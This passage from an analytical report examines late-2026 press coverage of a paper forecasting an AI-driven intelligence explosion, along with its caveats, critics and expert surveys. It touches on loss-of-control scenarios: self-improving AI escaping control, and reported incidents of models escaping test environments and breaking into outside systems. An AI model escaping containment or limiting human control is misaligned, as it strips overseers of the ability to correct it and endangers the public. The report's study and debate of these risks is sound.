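Two other warnings appeared within a week of the paper and used stronger language than it did. One was the passage in Anthropic's prospectus, which the press reported on 29 September. The other was an essay in TIME by the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who is not one of the paper's authors. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. The essay came out on 3 October, the day of Hinton's post about the paper.

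| Scenario | Whose warning | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Hinton and a colleague, backing an Anthropic researcher, in Semafor | 10 September |
| "One year perhaps" to set limits; self-improving AI escapes control | Hinton, after the briefing in Congress, in HuffPost Greece | 16 September, reported 22 September |
| Years of AI progress in months; a year's progress in five weeks | The paper, by Chan and colleagues | 28 September |
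| "The window for action may close" | The paper; Olson quotes it | 28 September |
| AI-enabled pandemics; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; large-scale labour disruption | GovAI's summary of the paper, by Chan and colleagues | 28 September |
| Loss of control, at the extreme with extinction | The paper | 28 September |
| Pre-emptive action by rival states; erosion of checks on power | The paper | 28 September |
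| An AI forms its own intermediate goals and limits human control | Hinton, in Koumpouras | 29 September |
| "Existential threat to humanity" | Anthropic's share prospectus, in Pazzanese | Reported 29 September |
| A 50% chance that everyone dies | Irving | 3 October |
| A terrorist attack with over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage; biological, chemical or cyber | The Belfer Center study, by Casper and colleagues; interview in Pazzanese | 15 October; 19 October |
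| An AI "Chernobyl"; power or financial systems fail; mass unemployment | Hinton in the Guardian, retold by Newpost | 4 November |
| Humanity better off without AI | Hinton, in Arseniou and Newpost | 4 November |

The paper's authors put no probability on any of the dangers and never mention chemical weapons, so a percentage chance of extinction or a reference to chemical weapons in a headline must have another source. Greek and Romanian headlines about the paper refer to the "godfathers" of AI, meaning Hinton and Bengio, while those about Hinton's own statements use the singular. This distinction doesn't help with Chinese headlines, because writers credited the whole paper to Hinton.

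Extinction is the hardest scenario to trace to a source. A late-September headline about it could be based on the paper, the prospectus or a warning from earlier that month, because all of them were about AI, came from well-known names and called for some restraint. The best test is whether the article describes AI doing the work of AI researchers, since Hinton's briefing in Congress is the only other warning in the table that clearly depends on that idea.

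## Doubts about the forecast and how the reports treated them

Most of the doubts that reached readers came from the paper itself. Under "Reality check", Olson lists in one sentence four things that could prevent an intelligence explosion: limited computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns and long training runs. Chan and colleagues discuss the same four and add a shortage of data. Axios readers didn't learn how each would slow the loop or how Chan and colleagues answer them. The answers vary a lot in quality. They have an estimate for diminishing returns based on historical data, but admit that they lack direct evidence on long training runs.

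### Diminishing returns

In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping progress at the same rate has taken more and more researchers, because earlier ones had already made the easy discoveries. The authors mean that each improvement takes more research than the last. Olson calls this "diminishing returns from expanding capabilities", which sounds instead as if AI would become less and less useful as it got cleverer.

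They answer that, on the historical estimates of *r*, a fully automated workforce would grow fast enough to overcome the problem. But the estimates are imprecise. For the three subfields of AI research, the 90% credible intervals (ranges with a 90% probability of containing the true value) run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last lies wholly above 1, the level below which the loop peters out.

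In their supplement, Chan and colleagues explain why the true value could be higher or lower than the estimates. The historical data come from years when companies were rapidly adding computing power, so some of the gains credited to better software may have depended on bigger computers. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. An explosion driven by software alone would have to happen on roughly the computers that already exist, and gains that depend on bigger computers would become rarer.

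On the other side, most estimates ignore improvements that companies make after a model's initial training. One brilliant researcher may also achieve things that no number of mediocre ones could, in which case more capable AI would add more to the workforce than the model assumes. Economists have checked equations of this kind only against growth of a few per cent a year. An *r* above 1 is a fair best guess, but it wouldn't be very surprising if it were wrong.

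### Computing power and data

AI systems doing research would need a company's computers both to run themselves and to run their experiments. Suppose, for illustration, that testing an idea takes an experiment a hundredth the size of the company's largest training run. The computers used for that run could do a hundred such experiments in the same time, whether the company had a thousand researchers or a million. More efficient software doesn't help much if the company uses it to train a more powerful model, because the experiments then have to grow in proportion.

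Chan and colleagues write that if experiments do have to grow in step, the limited data available suggest that a software-driven explosion is not possible. This is a much bigger concession than the phrase "computing constraints" in Olson's list suggests. They answer that researchers can already use small models to predict how some large ones will perform, and could get better at it. But small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, so they call the evidence mixed and ask for more of it.

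Olson leaves out the shortage of data. After 2028, sustaining even today's rate of progress will probably require more new internet data than people produce, and people may also struggle to produce useful examples for a system that is better than they are. In mathematics and programming, companies have worked around this by letting models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. The same method suits AI research, because an agent can change some code and soon see whether the change helped. It suits biology less well, because feedback is slower and more expensive. An explosion might therefore produce AI that is extraordinarily good at improving AI but less good at curing diseases.

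### Hard tasks and long training runs

If AI did nine-tenths of the research instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their usual speed, the research would go only ten times as fast. The five-week figure is based on that same speed-up, so even a small share of tasks that AI couldn't speed up could make a large difference to the forecast.

The paper cites the economic model that Davidson and Korinek helped to write, in which automation overcomes such bottlenecks if it spreads quickly enough. It acknowledges that this support is indirect. The model covers hardware as well as software, while the paper is about an explosion from software alone, and nobody has good data on which tasks will remain difficult.

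The largest training runs can take three months or more. If progress were ten times faster than it is today, a three-month run would span two and a half years' worth of progress at today's pace, and the new model would be badly out of date when it was finished. Progress can therefore become that fast only if training gets much shorter.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could keep improving an existing model instead of starting again, and that more efficient training would shorten the runs. By their own arithmetic, software quality would have doubled eight or nine times by the time progress is ten times as fast, so a model of today's ability that now takes three months to train would take about six hours on the same machines. A company would want a better model than today's, which would take longer. They say it is "unclear" how far these methods can go.

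정 mentions none of these obstacles and quotes no outside sceptic. Readers of iNews24 therefore had little reason to doubt the forecast, unless they noticed that it depended on a trend continuing.

### Critics of the argument

Searches found no critic who responded to the paper by name. Of the reports compared here, only Segye Ilbo's set an outside sceptic, Jensen Huang, against the authors. But the general argument had many critics, some of whom had already published.

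Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, made the sceptical case on 27 September, the day before the paper came out, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), a guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion. Smith (2026) summarises the post in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* Naam argued that progress hadn't yet accelerated and that OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short pieces of research. He also argued that each gain in AI's ability should speed up research by less than the one before, and that faster progress would take exponentially more computing power and money. In a later post he argued that large groups of AI agents are less effective than many people believe. If he is right, the paper's millions of AI researchers would do the work of far fewer human ones.

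The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas published a more technical critique in mid-November. According to Smith, they accept that AI progress has accelerated, which Naam had denied, but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They also fitted an economic model to the data and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

That conclusion doesn't contradict the paper, whose equation already includes a term for ideas getting harder to find. The forecast depends on whether extra researchers contribute enough to outweigh the growing difficulty. The rising cost is a stronger objection. Automation would make research labour cheap, but not chips, and if chips account for most of the extra cost, then the critics have found that limits on computing are slowing research.

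The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees. Smith quotes him on how quickly AI went from unreliable addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics because answers can be checked and AI can practise thousands of times. The comparison is good but limited, because checking a proof takes few resources, whereas testing whether an idea improves a large model may take a large experiment.

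Smith has come to doubt that this is the right debate for AI safety. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, distinguishes claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. Somebody could accept the paper's claim that AI will do more and more AI research and still think the five weeks absurd.

### Do the authors gain from the claim?

Five of the 22 authors work for companies that develop AI, counting Song, who has a job at Meta. A forecast that such companies may soon have the equivalent of millions of top researchers is also good advertising for them. The Future of Life Institute's *are we close to an intelligence explosion* makes a general form of this objection, saying that readers should be skeptical of insiders' predictions because big companies have an incentive to create hype. It adds that Hinton and Bengio, who don't work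 for those companies, also expect superintelligence in as little as five years.

The recommendations are the authors' best reply to the suggestion that they only want to impress investors, because someone with that aim would be unlikely to ask for such oversight. According to GovAI's summary, Chan and colleagues want auditors embedded in the leading companies, a limit on how fast capabilities grow, and an option to shut experiments down.

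A cynic could answer that regulation often protects established companies from new competitors. That objection applies less to the paper than to most proposals, because its authors think the strictest reporting and auditing rules best suit companies whose AI's ability to do AI research is at the frontier or above some threshold. A small newcomer would mostly escape those rules.

But the recommendations show only that the authors are sincere, and sincere people can still overestimate their own work. The paper's main figures on automation also come from some of the authors' employers. IFP, an American think tank, examined a similar claim by insiders in the July letter on pacing AI research, which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed by then. It found evidence of rapid progress towards full automation, but much less understanding of how far automation would speed up AI or how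 dangerous that would be. It still thought some preparation was worthwhile.

Mandatory reporting would help with this problem too. Chan and colleagues want companies to disclose how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems, because better estimates of *r* require those figures. Disclosure would let outsiders check the forecast, so even readers who think it is hype have a reason to support the proposal.

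### Huang, Hinton and the bus

Huang attacked Hinton in an episode of Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast published on 23 September, five days before the paper. Hinton answered in October. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, a report for The Next Web on 16 October, covers the attack and the answer together, so readers could easily mistake the attack for a response to the paper.

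Huang said of Hinton that "all of his predictions have been wrong". He objected in particular to Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades, calling the estimate "not grounded on science". Hinton replied in the Guardian on 13 October that he wasn't predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk. He said you wouldn't get on a bus if you heard there was a 10% possibility of it crashing. He added that a few years ago people had dismissed the idea of rogue AI agents learning to talk to each other as science fiction, and that it had now happened.

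The bus comparison shows why a 10% risk would be unacceptable, but it doesn't answer Huang's complaint that the 10% figure is unsupported, because the passenger is simply given the number. The rogue agents are better evidence against the charge that Hinton is always wrong, though they don't support any particular percentage either.

None of this bears on the paper's argument. The paper gives no probability of extinction, and *r* does not depend on Hinton's past predictions. But the exchange does affect how the coverage reads, because newsrooms that introduced the paper as a warning from the godfathers of AI had asked readers to trust Hinton. An attack on his record could then look like a refutation of the paper. A report that had explained the loop would have been much less vulnerable to such an attack.

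Huang also told Klein that AI companies that lack control of their systems should not ship them. His position is closer to the authors' than Segye Ilbo's headline suggests, since they too would make deployment depend on adequate safety measures. The authors go further because they expect the danger to arise inside the company, possibly before there is anything to ship.

### The letter of 400 scientists

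On the day Hinton's interview appeared, he and Bengio signed an open letter with hundreds of other scientists. News organisations gave slightly different numbers of signatories. Reuters ran the headline *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). A story by the Spanish agency EFE, published by CNN Chile as *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo*, gives more than 410 in the headline and 420 from over thirty countries in the text.

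The letter's signatories want an international body to set common standards for containing AI models and to record containment failures. They were responding to the series of incidents in which models had escaped their test environments and broken into outside systems. Вильтовский writes in *«Крёстные отцы ИИ» и 400 учёных потребовали запереть мощные нейросети в «песочницах»*, an article for the Russian site Lifehacker, that the signatories also want autonomous models kept off the internet until someone has shown them to be safe.

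These accounts describe a letter about containment and cybersecurity, and don't mention the paper or an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues also recommend isolated networks and international sharing of incident reports, but containment standards would make sense even if AI never improved again.

Вильтовский reports that Yann LeCun refused to sign and blamed the incidents on ordinary mistakes by developers. LeCun was therefore disputing the evidence about control, and someone could agree with him and still expect AI research to speed up tenfold. The Russian headline uses the plural "godfathers of AI", as do the Greek and Romanian headlines about the paper, so readers cannot tell from the plural which warning a Russian article is about.

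### What researchers thought in 2025

Two studies give a better idea of expert opinion than a quarrel between two famous men does. Both use evidence from the summer of 2025, more than a year before the paper appeared.

CSET held an expert workshop in July 2025 and published its report in January 2026. The participants disagreed about whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or to level off, even if companies kept using more AI in their research. CSET concluded that new data might not settle the argument, because the participants started from different assumptions about how AI research works. For example, a rise in AI-written code would be evidence of acceleration to someone who thinks research depends mainly on running many experiments, but not to someone who thinks it depends mainly on brilliant ideas. CSET still recommended preparing at once, because an explosion might be difficult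 to detect or rule out in advance.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, published in March 2026. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

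Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and 16 expressed some scepticism about explosive growth for technical reasons. At least 11 therefore did both, which makes sense if AI research could escape human oversight without accelerating very much. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

The interviewees raised several of the factors that the paper says could slow an intelligence explosion. Eleven mentioned computing power and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. A PhD student explained that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while AI models tend to learn what is typical. Choosing what to work on may be the hard task to automate.

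Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, whereas academics more often saw major obstacles. Some interviewees thought company staff had seen progress more closely. Others pointed out that believers are more likely to join such companies, and that the companies have investors to please and a reason to exaggerate. Academics face pressures too, and one PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A year before Chinese technology outlets made RSI a buzzword, a professor from China reported that people on the social network Weibo didn't think an intelligence explosion was possible.

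None of these figures shows what AI researchers in general believe, though the interviews are better evidence of why experts disagree. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 86% who didn't take part may have been less interested in the subject. Field's team recruited ten of the 25 participants through professional contacts and recommendations. The first author alone developed the categories for the analysis, and Claude, Anthropic's model, sorted the interviewees' positions for the charts.

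The interviews are also dated. The interviewees talked about AI that could handle programming tasks of one or two hours, and several saw a 40-hour task as a future milestone. By the following spring, Anthropic was citing a model that could work for at least 16 hours.

### Evidence from November

Chan and colleagues borrow a test from economists who study recursive self-improvement. Acceleration is self-sustaining if AI can speed up progress without any growth in human labour, computing power for training or other inputs from outside the loop. An intelligence explosion in the paper's sense requires at least self-sustaining acceleration. Chan and colleagues leave a precise definition for later work, so people could still disagree about whether an explosion had begun.

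METR's assessment of 5 November bears most directly on the question. It found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. In a passage Smith quotes, METR rules out faster growth in training computing power as the cause and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The assessment badly weakens Naam's claim that there was no sign of acceleration.

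The estimate doesn't show that the acceleration will continue. If *r* is below 1, giving AI a large share of the research should still produce a burst of faster progress before diminishing returns slow it, and its early months could look just like the start of an explosion. The estimate also covers only one company and tasks with clear goals, which are the easiest to train AI on. Smith notes that METR relied on Anthropic's internal measure of ability instead of the better-known public one.

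The sceptics can also point to data from OpenAI. According to Smith, Theo Jaffee noted on X that these data showed AI hadn't yet fully automated even the smaller research tasks. Failures on short tasks matter because longer projects are made up of such tasks. In a made-up example where agents finish half of their short tasks without help, a project of five such tasks in a row would succeed about 3% of the time, assuming each task succeeds independently of the others and nobody steps in.

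Jaffee's reading seems to conflict with GovAI's summary, in which Chan and colleagues cite OpenAI's September statement that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take staff days. Both can be true if "routinely" means often rather than reliably, or if staff chose the longer tasks carefully. Neither account shows how quickly failures are becoming rarer, which matters more for an intelligence explosion than how common they are now.
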